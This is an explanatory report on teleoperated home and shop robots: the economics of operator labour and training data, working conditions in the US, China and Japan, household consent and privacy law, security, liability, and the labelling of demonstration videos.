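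A fleet owner can value an hour of data more directly, by the operator time it saves. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots has a 30% operator share after 100,000 hours of recordings, and its annual operator bill is $109.5 million. If the share from then on is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, one more hour of recording would cut the next year's bill by about $550, many times what that hour costs to record.

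After a million hours, which ten thousand robots would reach in about six months, the share would be 9.5% and one more hour would save $17. Ten times as much data makes each new hour worth about a thirtieth as much, because the share is already lower and each hour is a smaller addition to the total. By then the company would lose about $11 on each operator hour, so the recordings would still be worth making if all of them were usable, but not if only half were. A company with 100 robots would save about $5 from an hour that saved the larger company $550, so a small fleet's own savings cannot justify the loss.

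These figures apply to additional recordings of similar work. A company can keep new recordings valuable by having operators handle unusual problems and letting the robot do routine work alone, which also costs less.

If a company can get the same improvement from data bought at $70 an hour, or from reinforcement learning on the robot's unaided attempts, an hour of home recording is worth no more than the substitute costs, however much it saves. This limit is approximate because purchased recordings from a different robot body are an imperfect substitute.

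### Whether cheaper robots favour remote labour

Isaac 1 costs $7,999, 40% as much as NEO. A robot at that price that worked as fast as NEO and lasted as long would cut the cost of a human-equivalent hour by $3.30, whoever controlled it. Under full teleoperation by Americans, the cost would fall from $55 to $52, which few customers would notice. With only 4% teleoperation, it would fall from $7.50 to $4.20. Cheaper hardware therefore cuts the hourly cost by a much larger proportion when the robot is mostly autonomous, though the saving is also substantial under full teleoperation if operators' wages are low. With Manila operators at $5 an hour, the cost of full teleoperation would fall from $15.50 to $12.20.

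Companies that depend on expensive operators have more reason to buy better robots than cheaper ones. Under full teleoperation, if a robot worked at 60% of a person's speed instead of 50%, it could cost $60,000 and still provide an hour of housework for the original $55. If only 4% of the work were teleoperated, the same improvement would justify a price of about $25,000. A robot without fingers, such as Isaac 1, makes sense if it will mostly work by itself, but a simple gripper that slows an operator down wastes the operator's time, the most expensive part of the service.

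Cheaper hardware also makes it cheaper to let robots wait for an operator, which brings the number of robots per operator closer to the average. The saving from autonomy depends on wages and hardly at all on hardware. Cutting the intervention share from 100% to 4% saves about $35,000 per robot a year with American operators, $7,000 with operators who cost $5 an hour, and $2,500 if only Manila wages are counted. A company that has already moved its operators to Manila has much less to gain from replacing them, and could sell cheap, remotely operated robots for years before the software was worth its cost.

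## Who the operators are and whose jobs change

Some operators, like those in Manila, help robots that already work for customers. Many others instead do chores through a robot, or with their own hands in front of a camera, so that developers can train policies on the recordings.

### Recording in American workshops

Fernando Flores works for Encord, a San Francisco startup that sells training data. He can spend eight hours a day using mechanical controllers to make nearby robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. After each attempt he checks for spills, pours the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times, according to the Los Angeles Times account in the Miami Herald, *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (June 2026). Flores said the repetition can cause "some discomfort". The account doesn't mention any injury, his pay or the terms of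 his contract.

The job takes some judgement. Flores moves the mug and changes the objects around the coffee maker to vary the recordings, and he deletes attempts in which he spills. In a replica home in Hayward, colleagues open and close the fridge, whisk liquid in a bowl and sort silverware. One scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, then uses the controls to steer the arms and put everything in a tray. Another plugs cables into penny-sized sockets all day, because data-centre builders want robots that can do it.

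In 2024 Tesla advertised up to $48 an hour for "data collection operators", who wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets to supply movements for its humanoid robot, Optimus (Fortune, 2024). Operators there have worked seven-hour shifts for $25 to $48 an hour and have complained of neck and back pain and severe motion sickness, according to DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review investigation. Nobody has published how common these complaints are.

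Robotics Center, a vendor of robot data services, advises against such long shifts. Its guide recommends 45 minutes of teleoperation followed by 15 minutes of rest, with at most four to six hours of active work a day, because controlling the arms and hands precisely for long periods can cause repetitive strain injuries. This is company advice, not a medical standard, but the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, since rest breaks cost it money.

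Encord charges customers up to $1,000 for an hour of training data, more than 20 times Tesla's top hourly wage. Labour may account for much of that difference. If Encord's staff, like AgiBot's collectors, spend less than a tenth of each shift recording usable data, an hour of data takes more than ten hours of work, which would cost over $480 at Tesla's top rate.

### Recording in China

China has far more of these workers, and they earn much less. By January 2026 local governments had opened more than 40 robot training centres, about two dozen of them fully operational, according to a Rest of World investigation described in SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026). In one centre, a Shanghai startup employs hundreds of young people, who wear headsets and exoskeletons (frames worn on the body) to fold clothes, stack blocks and open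 and close a microwave door hundreds of times. A part-time worker there, a 20-year-old computer science student, called it "a fine gig, though it's a bit boring". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that each robot at the largest centre, in Beijing, has its own trainer. One of the trainers told China Daily (2026) that the job does not require much education.

Other people record at home, without a robot. In June 2026 Rest of World described Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her 50s in Shandong province, who films herself doing chores for six hours a day. She earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour, slightly less than AgiBot's collectors. Working 22 days a month, she would earn 2,640 yuan (about $390). She said no one had paid her to cook and do laundry before. She can look after her teenage son while she works.

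Longyu Big Data, which supplies data to robot developers, offers home collectors 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, according to *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026). Stay-at-home mothers make up nearly 60% of its team of about 100. One of them uses a handheld gripper to pick up toy cars and building blocks while her two children sleep. Wang Yanan, who collects data full-time for another supplier, usually earns 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, but only about 5,000 when tasks are scarce or difficult.

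Hu reports that many robot companies hire collectors through outsourcing firms. When orders fall, collectors can therefore bear the loss before the robot company does. Collectors are also easy to find. Across the whole humanoid-robot sector, including engineers, job postings rose 409% in the first five months of 2025 from a year earlier and the number of job seekers rose 396%, according to figures from the recruitment platform Zhaopin cited by Xinhua Silk Road. Employers therefore had little reason to raise pay.

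The online retailer JD.com has the largest plan. It is working with the city of Suqian to produce 10 million hours of training data in two years, and intends eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 other people. If all of them contributed equally, each would work less than 17 hours, or about three of Gao's days, which could bring many families a little extra money. The same hours would give only about 2,500 people full-time work for the two years.

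### Whether operators train their own replacements

If a robot learns to pour coffee from Flores's demonstrations, a barista may lose some work. Flores is not a barista, and although Encord would no longer need him to pour coffee, it could move him to the fridge door. Critics who argue that operators are training their own replacements treat recording a job and doing that job as the same work.

Some workers produce training data for robots while doing their ordinary jobs. Thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras that film their every movement, and their employers' footage goes to developers of factory robots. Many of these workers fear surveillance and losing their jobs, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026). In the Chinese province of Guangdong, the data supplier Carson Lin asks factories to let their staff wear head cameras and wrist sensors.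 When owners worry that this will slow production, Lin tells them that the trained robots will one day work in their factories. JD.com's programme in Suqian also films workers at a kiwifruit farm and a home for elderly people.

A single packer who refuses to be recorded gives up any payment for it but is no less likely to be replaced by a robot, because the robot's control policy learns from thousands of people. A whole workforce could bargain for a share of the money the robots later save, but a worker paid only an hourly wage for recording has no claim on those savings, however long developers use the footage.

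Operators who correct working robots are the clearest case of people reducing the need for their own work. The World of Chinese describes a laboratory where trainers step in when a robot gets stuck folding clothes, and the robot gradually learns to handle similar situations by itself. Recordings from Weave's laundry robots also reduced the need for help. If a customer's robot relied on one particular person for help, that person would be working towards their own redundancy.

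The sociologist Antonio Casilli disputes the wider forecast that automation will end human work. According to the account reproduced in Casilli (2025), *Review of My Book “Waiting for Robots” in the MIT Technology Review*, automation divides jobs into smaller and more demeaning tasks, often hidden from the customer. Remote correction fits this description well, since an operator in Manila who picks up fallen cans does a fragment of a shop assistant's job out of the shopper's sight. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen likewise expects robots to need people for "exception handling" even after they have mastered harder tasks. But we can't infer from this how many people the remaining work will employ.

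### When operator jobs grow and when they shrink

The amount of operator work depends on three numbers:

operator hours = robots × working hours per robot × intervention share

If working hours stay the same, operator jobs increase when the number of robots grows by a larger factor than the share of robot time that needs an operator falls. A company that cuts that share from 30% to 4% needs 7.5 times as many robots to keep the same number of operators. With five times as many robots, it would employ a third fewer operators, and with ten times as many, a third more.

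The table shows an imaginary fleet whose robots each work four hours a day. The share halves every year, while the fleet grows quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Year | Robots | Growth since the year before | Intervention share | Eight-hour operator shifts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | | 50% | 2,500 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 4 times | 25% | 5,000 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 3 times | 12.5% | 7,500 |
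| 4 | 240,000 | 2 times | 6.3% | 7,500 |
| 5 | 360,000 | 1.5 times | 3.1% | 5,600 |
| 6 | 432,000 | 1.2 times | 1.6% | 3,400 |

Operator jobs triple in two years, level off when the fleet only doubles, and then fall by more than half, even though the company has more robots than ever. A rise followed by a decline is the most likely pattern, because sales have to slow once most interested households own a robot, while the share of work that needs an operator can keep falling. If that share stopped falling at 4%, a million such robots would need 20,000 operator shifts a day, and every new robot would add to them.

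The evidence so far comes from the early stage. Astro Robotics roughly doubled its number of operators between late 2023 and late 2025, while its Japanese partner was working towards full autonomy. 1X plans to raise its yearly output at least tenfold. With a fleet ten times as large, 1X would need fewer operators only if the number of operators per robot fell to less than a tenth of its starting level.

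Total employment also doesn't show where the jobs are. Encord planned to open a teleoperation centre in Hayward, where hundreds of operators would find out where the robots fail. Once the patterns were clear, Hansen said, the company could move the work abroad or to the American Midwest. The operators in Hayward would then lose their jobs to other operators, regardless of how much the robots had learned. Tutor Intelligence, which is training robot arms for factory work in Massachusetts, already employs only ten operators in Boston, with the rest in other countries. In China, the head of Wang Yanan's company expects data collection to move to smaller cities, where land and labour are cheaper.

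Data collection jobs may be less secure than jobs correcting robots, because their number does not grow with the number of robots in use. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that there was not yet enough evidence that teleoperation and first-person video could produce robots that work in any setting. Developers will stop buying recordings if these methods fail. Even if they succeed, developers will need fewer recordings for each new task, as NVIDIA did with GR00T 2, and will keep buying them only as long as there are enough new tasks. Wang Yanan has already changed work twice, from delivering food to collecting data for self-driving cars, and then to collecting data for robots.

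### Cleaners, carers and shop staff

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimated in 2021 that the world had 75.6 million domestic workers aged 15 and over. They made up 2.3% of all workers and 4.5% of employees. Half worked in Asia and the Pacific and 23% in the Americas.

Economists usually separate three effects of automation on employment. Machines displace people from some tasks. The service becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it, which creates work in the tasks that people still do. The technology also creates new tasks, such as repairing the machines. Remote operation adds a fourth possibility, in which a person still does the task but from somewhere else.

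Robots have hardly begun to displace workers in homes. Many humanoids still struggle to open doors, fridges and washing machines smoothly, because they lack information about where to grasp or how hard to push, pull or twist. A Nautilus interviewee pointed out that humanoids that run and do backflips still cannot tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. At a robotics debate with 3,000 attendees, 80% did not expect robots to replace human workers soon. Roboticists know the machines best, though the Nautilus interviewer wondered whether they also have a professional interest in avoiding hype. Lists of tasks that robots cannot do go out of date quickly. HomeBody's humanoid, for example, can already open a kitchen drawer. But a cleaner has to do dozens of tasks in one visit, so a robot that can do half of them would still leave the rest to a person.

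In Beijing, Daniel Wang paid 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour home visit from a robot built by X Square Robot, a Shenzhen company. The robot took an hour to fold about three garments and another to arrange the shoes. A human housekeeper came with it and did most of the chores. The robot was there mainly to collect data, so the visit gave the housekeeper paid work and did not displace any workers.

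If robots improve, the same arrangement could reduce the housekeeper's hours. If a robot takes over one hour of a three-hour visit, households would have to book 50% more visits to keep the total hours of paid housekeeping the same. If it takes over half the work, they would have to book twice as many. A lower price will attract some new customers, but it cannot fall by the whole value of the saved hour, because the robot also costs money. Demand would therefore have to respond strongly to price to make up for the lost hours.

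Robots also do housework that nobody was paid for. A family that has never hired a cleaner puts no cleaner out of work by buying a NEO, so the number of robots sold is a poor measure of the number of jobs lost. The two numbers will be closest where many households employ domestic workers.

Remote operation can take a cleaner's work away without any automation. In June 2026 Gatsby, a humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco, used an operator in Mexico to clean an American home. One of its founders, Aron Frishberg, admitted that things go wrong and that precise hand movements are very hard. If the service improves, San Francisco would lose cleaning work and Mexico would gain operating work. The number of hours gained depends on the robot's speed and how much of its time requires an operator. A robot that works at half human speed needs 200 hours to do 100 hours' cleaning. Under full teleoperation,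 operators would work all 200 hours, twice as many as the cleaners lost. If operators were engaged for 30% of the robot's time, they would work 60 hours, and at 4% only eight. At that speed, the move adds more hours of work than it removes only if operators are engaged for more than half of the robot's time.

The new jobs rarely suit the people who lose the old ones. Longyu Big Data accepts applicants aged 18 to 40 who have finished high school, and Telexistence's advert in Manila listed call-centre experience. Gao found recording work in her 50s, but a cleaner of the same age in San Francisco would be competing for it with people who accept $3 an hour. Robot maintenance requires different skills. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a robotics laboratory, observed by a researcher for a year, where repairs to a humanoid often took several days to two weeks and occupied several people.

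Carers' jobs are better protected than cleaners' because much of the work involves another person's body. The ILO's definition of domestic work covers both direct care, such as washing and feeding someone, and indirect care, such as cooking and laundry. The household robots now on sale attempt only indirect care, though the Beijing training centre includes simulated settings for elderly care. A live-in carer often does both. If a robot took over the laundry, a family could have the carer spend more time with the person they look after, or pay for fewer hours. The choice will depend on the family's budget and on how hard it is to find carers.

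In shops, robots have so far taken over single tasks, such as restocking drinks at FamilyMart. People still do the rest of the work, so an owner with one worker on duty cannot do without that worker, though an owner with two might send one home during quiet hours. Where owners cannot find enough staff, as in much of Japan, the robot mostly makes up for missing workers.

### Work for people who cannot travel to it

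Remote operation also gives jobs to people who could not otherwise do physical work. OryLab, a Tokyo company, opened a permanent café in June 2021 in which disabled people serve customers through robots. Its founders had tested this in a two-week trial with ten disabled workers, who controlled a robot by mouse or eye movements. *Avatar Work* (Takeuchi, 2020) found that the job was fulfilling and that each person's workload could be adjusted to their needs.

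By 2023 the café had 65 remote workers, whom it calls pilots. They worked from different parts of Japan in shifts of one to four hours, depending on how long each person could manage, with up to seven on duty at once. A 23-centimetre robot on each table lets a pilot explain the menu, take orders and talk to the guests. A 120-centimetre robot carries the drinks. OryLab now has more than 80 pilots, who work from their homes and hospital rooms. Some have trained as baristas and make coffee through a factory robot with two arms, a service that began because a former barista wanted to serve customers again.

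Normally each pilot controlled one robot. Barbareschi, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *'I am both here and there' Parallel Control of Multiple Robotic Avatars*, tested a system that lets one pilot use several to greet guests at the door, show them to a table, take the order and bring the drinks. From interviews, customer surveys and video, they found that pilots had more control over the visit, but the work was mentally harder and some customers were confused. Several of the researchers work for OryLab and one is a pilot, so they know the job unusually well but also have a reason to see it favourably.

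The researchers also point out a weakness of remote work for disabled people. Someone in a wheelchair who reaches a blocked door can call for help, but if a robot's connection fails, it stays where it is and its operator cannot attract anyone's attention.

Few disabled people in Japan have better options. Only 19% of those of working age have jobs, according to the Bloomberg calculation cited by Valdes in *Tokyo’s innovative robot cafe paves path for inclusive employment*. The café paid 1,000 yen ($8.80) an hour in 2021, which Fermin Koop of ZME Science called the standard wage in Japan. If seven pilots worked throughout the café's eight-hour day, seven days a week, 80 people would average about five hours a week each, perhaps a little more now that pilots also lead walking tours. Such short hours suit people who tire quickly, but they bring in only about $44 a week.

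The café has no plan to replace its pilots. It states on its website that its robots "are not AI", and guests pay 2,200 yen for admission, one drink and the pilots' service. They are buying contact with a person, which an autonomous robot would remove. Few households would pay extra for a stranger to fold their shirts, which limits how far this business model can spread. It is better suited to shops, museums and hotels, where talking to visitors is part of the job.

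Older workers could benefit in the same way, because using a controller takes less strength than mopping. But no study has followed older operators, and Longyu's age limit of 40 suggests that some employers do not want them. The physical strain also depends on the equipment. OryLab's pilots use a mouse, a touch screen or their eyes, which is much easier on the body than wearing Tesla's suits and headsets.

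### Where the risks go

Remote work removes some dangers. Goertz's operators stayed behind a protective window, an excavator driver at a distant desk breathes no dust, and operators in Manila don't have to stand in a refrigerated back room. Mark Graham, the geographer who foresees a worldwide market for physical labour, argues that risk can move instead of disappearing. An operator who escapes the dust may face surveillance, isolation and low pay.

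Operators are monitored as part of the job, because their employer sells a record of everything they do or uses it to train robots. This gives the employer much more detail than an office cleaner's employer, who usually knows only whether the office is clean. AgiBot's logs, for example, show how many items each operator handled in an hour. A manager could use the same figures to set targets or dismiss the slowest operators.

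Isolation varies more among operators. Home collectors work alone, while Astro Robotics' staff share an office. Operators can also be hidden from the people they serve. Just Tech's researcher watched a speaker at a technology conference ask a humanoid for a hug while an operator in a headset, out of the audience's sight, controlled it. Hiding operators makes their skill easy to overlook and responsibility harder to establish when a robot hurts someone.

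Low pay is the hardest of the three to judge, because it depends on what the pay is compared with. Ordinary pay in Manila would be very low in Tokyo, and a job that is good by local standards may still leave most of the gain with the companies.

Fairwork, a research project that Graham directs, already scores digital labour platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. It proposes that an independent body, rather than the robot company, certify how operators are treated. Better pay would cost little where robots are mostly autonomous. Doubling the top Manila wage of $1.80 an hour would add nine cents to each robot-hour if an operator looks after 20 robots, but $1.80 under full teleoperation.

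Certification depends on pressure from buyers, however. A household choosing between NEO and Isaac might prefer the company with a certificate, because it knows that a remote operator may be controlling the robot in its kitchen. A developer who buys a thousand hours of video from an outsourcing firm faces no such pressure from customers, and the workers who produce that video are among the worst paid.

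The law could protect these workers without buyers' help. On 12 June 2026 the ILO's member states, employers and workers adopted the first international convention on platform work, according to ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026). It applies to both employees and the self-employed (Eurofound, 2026), and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds covered. A mother who receives daily recording tasks through an online platform would probably be covered. Staff on ordinary contracts in an office like Astro Robotics' might not be, because their employer may not count as a platform. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) notes that governments must still decide whether to ratify the convention, and it will not bind China, India or the Philippines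 unless they do.

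## What households consent to and what buyers are told

When an operator tidies a kitchen through a robot, the recording shows the operator's work, the kitchen and anyone who walks through it. A company therefore needs the household's permission, whether it wants the recordings or only to sell remote cleaning. So far, robot makers have promised much more in interviews and on their websites than in their contracts.

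### What owners of NEO and Isaac agree to

NEO's owner must consent to each session with a remote operator and can end it at any time, and the operators work in the United States, according to Shapiro (2025) in *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches*, an article written with help from ChatGPT. The Jerusalem Post reported that owners can declare parts of the home off limits and that the software can blur people to hide them from the operator. Rings around NEO's ears light up blue during a session, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

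1X uses data from NEO's work to improve its software unless the owner opts out. In an FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), it says it does not sell the data or use them to build a profile of the owner. Shapiro also reports that data sent to 1X's servers to fulfil a request are not stored. The recordings that train NEO must be stored, so owners need to know which data each promise covers.

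When they placed their deposits, buyers of 1X's NEO robot accepted the *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), in which they confirm that they have read and consent to the company's privacy policy. But the *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the version dated the day before pre-orders opened, covers contact details, payments, cookies and website visits, and does not mention the robot's cameras, microphones, operators or training. It also allows 1X to transfer personal information in a merger or sale, which would matter to NEO's owners if the same rule applied to recordings of their homes.

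Buyers will see 1X's full terms of sale only when they come to pay for the robot. They can cancel and recover the $200 deposit until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, so anyone who waits longer could lose the deposit before reading the terms. Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, is more specific about the data its robot sends. Its *Spot Privacy Notice*, for a four-legged robot, lists the operating data sent, such as falls and collisions, and excludes images and sound unless the user chooses to send them.

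Weave's operators see less. Isaac 0 stands still, and during a correction the operator receives diagnostic information and video from its head and wrist cameras, but no sound, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. The robot folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself but needs help with trousers, pillowcases and underwear, so operators still handle some of the most private laundry.

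Isaac 1 will see more of the home because it makes beds and picks up dirty clothes. New Atlas reports that it can physically disable its cameras when it is not working. Weave describes the robot as autonomous by default, with remote help "when needed to guarantee we complete tasks" (quoted on a personal blog, Reece 2026). NEO's remote sessions are scheduled in advance, but a correction that lasts a few seconds leaves no time to ask permission from an owner who is out. Weave's customers therefore probably consent to remote help in general, not to each takeover.

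### What refusing costs

Reece thinks that a home robot isn't ready for sale until it can work by itself and keep everything private to the home. Owners who agree can refuse all remote help, but they would lose much of what they paid for. When NEO's pre-orders opened, BGR estimated that the robot probably couldn't do any task longer than about 30 seconds on its own. Without operators it would open the door and fetch things, but it probably would not do the laundry. An Isaac 0 owner who refused help would still get T-shirts folded.

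Partial refusals also have drawbacks. If an owner bars Isaac 1 from a bedroom, it cannot make the bed there. Blurring people hides their faces but leaves letters, photographs and medicine bottles visible, and it may make it harder for an operator to judge where a child's hand is. The head of Zeroth, another robot company, told The Verge that teleoperation in homes would be necessary for safety, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). If so, an owner who blocks operators may also lose a safeguard.

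A household should lose much less by opting out of training, because the operator can do the same chore whether or not 1X keeps the recording. But in the interview quoted by Road to VR, Børnich said that people who buy NEO in 2026 accept a "social contract" in which 1X needs their data to improve the product, and that the robot can be more useful to those who share more. He did not explain what a household that shares less would lose.

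### Paying with money and recordings

Some data help the household that supplies them, such as where it keeps the mugs. Ted Persson of EQT, which invested in 1X, expects each NEO to learn such preferences. But every robot gets the general improvements through the same software updates. If 10,000 households share data, each supplies about a ten-thousandth of it, so opting out would barely slow the progress of a household's own robot, while sharing exposes its home. A household that cares only about itself would therefore opt out, and if most did, the data flywheel would stop. 1X avoids this partly by making sharing the default.

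The household also can't tell what its recordings are worth. Suppose a NEO subscriber books one hour of Expert Mode a week and only a quarter of each session is usable. At the Chinese market price of $70 to $140 for an hour of robot data, a year's recordings would be worth $910 to $1,820, or 15% to 30% of the $5,988 the subscriber pays that year. The household cannot claim all of that value, since 1X pays the operator, but without customers the company would have to find and furnish the rooms itself.

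Early customers get the worst bargain because they supply the most valuable recordings and receive the least capable robot, yet pay the same price as everyone else. Early recordings are worth more because each new hour saves the company less operator pay as its stock of data grows. One reader commented under New Atlas' article that a company wanting help with its research should pay for it, or at least provide the product free. X Square Robot came close to this in Beijing with cheap home visits that included a human housekeeper.

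Customers who return a rented robot can't easily get their data back. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who formerly headed the internet bureau of the New York Attorney General's office, told TechRadar that training a model on someone's data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that learned from data in their homes. Of the 870 people who answered, 409 were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, and 340 called it a total breach of privacy. Another 73 had always dreamed of such a robot, and 48 were happy for it to train in their home. The respondents chose to take part, and the options mixed enthusiasm for robots with views on data, so the poll is a poor guide to how many people would buy one. It still suggests that even people who want the robot are uneasy about the data it would collect.

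### Guests, children and staff

Only the owner approves an operator's session, but a dinner guest, a visiting child or a cleaner may also be in the room. 1X's *NEO* lists two fisheye cameras and four microphones on the robot. The robot's ear rings warn only people who know what they mean, and they also show the state of the battery. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics*, guidance from a professional association, recommends notices at the entrances to places where robots work, with a contact for privacy questions. A household could put one by the front door, but few guests would expect a privacy notice in a home.

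Domestic staff have less freedom to refuse than guests, who can leave. A nanny who objects to the robot may have to give up the job. If the robot records how the nanny tidies the playroom, the recording might also help to automate part of that work.

Children cannot agree for themselves. Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, asked parents for verifiable consent during setup, according to its *Privacy policy*. The only statements about children in 1X's policy are that its website is not directed to them and that the company does not knowingly collect their information, but an operator working through a robot in a family's living room would know that children lived there.

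Supporters of these robots reply that people already let housekeepers, electricians and plumbers see their homes, and that companies vet their operators. The comparison is partly fair, since an operator in another building cannot steal a ring and the robot records what its hands did. But a cleaner normally makes no recording, and the household knows who came. McGee points out that owners may think footage is private even though a court could order the company to hand it over.

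Vetting also has limits. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of recordings of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models built from videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully. The case shows why limiting what operators can see matters more than assurances about their character. It also shows that a regulator can order a company to delete a model even if nobody can remove one person's data from it.

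### Privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely household activities, but it covers a company that receives video from a home. The company needs a legal ground for each use of data that identify a person. If it relies on consent, people must give it by a clear act and be able to withdraw it just as easily, so a setting that shares recordings until the owner switches it off would not count as consent. The company could instead claim a legitimate interest in improving its robots, but it would have to weigh that against the interests of the people recorded, especially children. Guests also have rights, including the right to know who holds their data. If a separate company outside the EU supplies the operators, letting them watch the video counts as sending data abroad and requires further safeguards.

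1X is starting in the United States, where TechRadar counted only 20 states with general privacy laws in April 2025. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, so the promises on 1X's website have some legal force even if the contract omits them. A federal law requires parental consent before an online service collects data from children under 13, but only if the service is aimed at children or its provider knows it is dealing with a child.

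Some narrower laws protect people who never accepted the owner's terms. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. Under federal law, one participant's consent is usually enough, but an absent owner can't give it for a conversation between a nanny and a visitor. BGR reports that NEO's operators can hear through the robot, so these laws could affect 1X. Weave's Isaac 0 avoids the problem because it collects no sound. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect anyone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. Sony could not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognised faces.

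### What a stolen connection would allow

The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (October 2025) listed NEO as a potential hazard and noted no actual harm. Fortune has already reported a case in which a man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. Someone who took over a vacuum might see or hear inside a home, but with NEO they could also open the front door, search drawers, or carry off anything weighing up to 25 kilograms.

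An attacker might be able to take control of NEO with a stolen phone or password, without breaking into 1X's operator system, because owners can steer it from anywhere with a phone app and a headset. A former partner who still had access to the account might be able to do the same. Switching off the home's Wi-Fi would not reliably cut the connection, because NEO also uses 5G. A flaw in the shared software could expose every robot at once.

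The makers provide some protections. 1X gives NEO a soft body and covered joints, and Børnich says it will not pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. A software limit, though, would help only if an attacker could not remove it. Disabling Isaac 1's cameras protects the household only between chores. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products sold there to design them securely and to fix security weaknesses, usually for at least five years.

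### Who pays for damage

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* limit the company's total liability to the $200 deposit, even for negligence, as far as the law permits. These terms cover the reservation, and the later terms of sale may differ. If the terms of sale kept this limit, a customer whose vase an operator broke could recover at most $200. A guest who never accepted the contract could still sue for the full cost of an injury.

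Liability would depend on who or what was controlling the robot. American employers generally have to pay for harm caused by their employees' negligence at work, so 1X would usually be responsible for a mistake by its own operator. Responsibility would be harder to establish if the operator worked for a contractor. If the policy made the mistake, the question would be whether the product was defective. An owner steering from a phone could also be at fault. The injured person would need the company's record of who or what was controlling the robot at that moment.

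The EU's new product liability directive addresses part of this problem. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would apply to any NEO sold in the EU if 1X expands there in 2027 or later. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, and prevents them from excluding that liability by contract. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. But if an operator's clumsy movement injures someone and the robot isn't defective, the case would probably fall under national negligence law, where the injured person has to prove fault.

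### Who is steering in the video

People often decide whether to buy a robot, or invest in its maker, after watching a video. On 28 October 2026 Token Runner checked ten videos from six robot makers for a statement that the robot was acting by itself. The three from Figure, an American company, had one. A video from AgiBot was partly labelled. Three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH, a Chinese company, had no statement. Token Runner could not check 1X's video because it had no captions. None of the ten identified a moment when a person was steering.

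Ten videos are a small sample, but unlabelled ones reach many people. Unitree's launch post for its H2-X robot had 14.7 million impressions on X, and 1X's post of the NEO launch video had 69 million. Neither post's text included a label. Unitree had marked another post "Fully Autonomous" in September, so it labels autonomy at least sometimes, and a missing label makes remote operation more likely but does not prove it.

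The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee noticed that 1X's launch video labeled NEO's actions as autonomous when the robot got the door and put away the dishes. Børnich replied that every action shown with text from the robot's planner was fully autonomous. Viewers had to infer that an operator might have controlled NEO in the other scenes.

Buyers need to know whether a robot in a video is teleoperated, because a teleoperated video shows only that the hands can do the chore. Buyers would still depend on an operator's time and have to let that operator into their home remotely. Investors could mistake a company with good motors and skilled operators for one with a good control policy, and underestimate its future labour costs. New Atlas notes that Tesla's Optimus demonstrations in 2024 drew this kind of scrutiny. Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate progress. If a company films a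 teleoperated robot one year and an autonomous one doing the same chore the next, unlabelled videos would hide the progress between them.

Even when a video is accurately labeled "autonomous", buyers can learn little from it about the robot's reliability. In Figure's tests in 30 homes new to its robots, pre-training on human video raised the success rate from 9% to 56%. A company that filmed 25 attempts with the weaker policy would have about a 90% chance of at least one success to publish. With the stronger policy, three attempts would give about the same chance. The two videos could look equally convincing.

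No standards body appears to have published a rule for labelling these videos. Token Runner proposes that every robot video should come with the answer to one question, "Who's holding the controller?" A more informative label would add the intervention share, the number of attempts, the playback speed, and whether the robot had practised in that room. In its own tests, Figure counts an attempt as a failure if a person has to step in for safety.

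Advertising law in the United States and the EU prohibits misleading claims, but neither has a specific rule for robot videos. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not when a person is operating a machine that seems to act by itself. Companies that depend on operators have little reason to disclose this while their rivals stay silent. The self-driving car companies similarly refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their staff step in.
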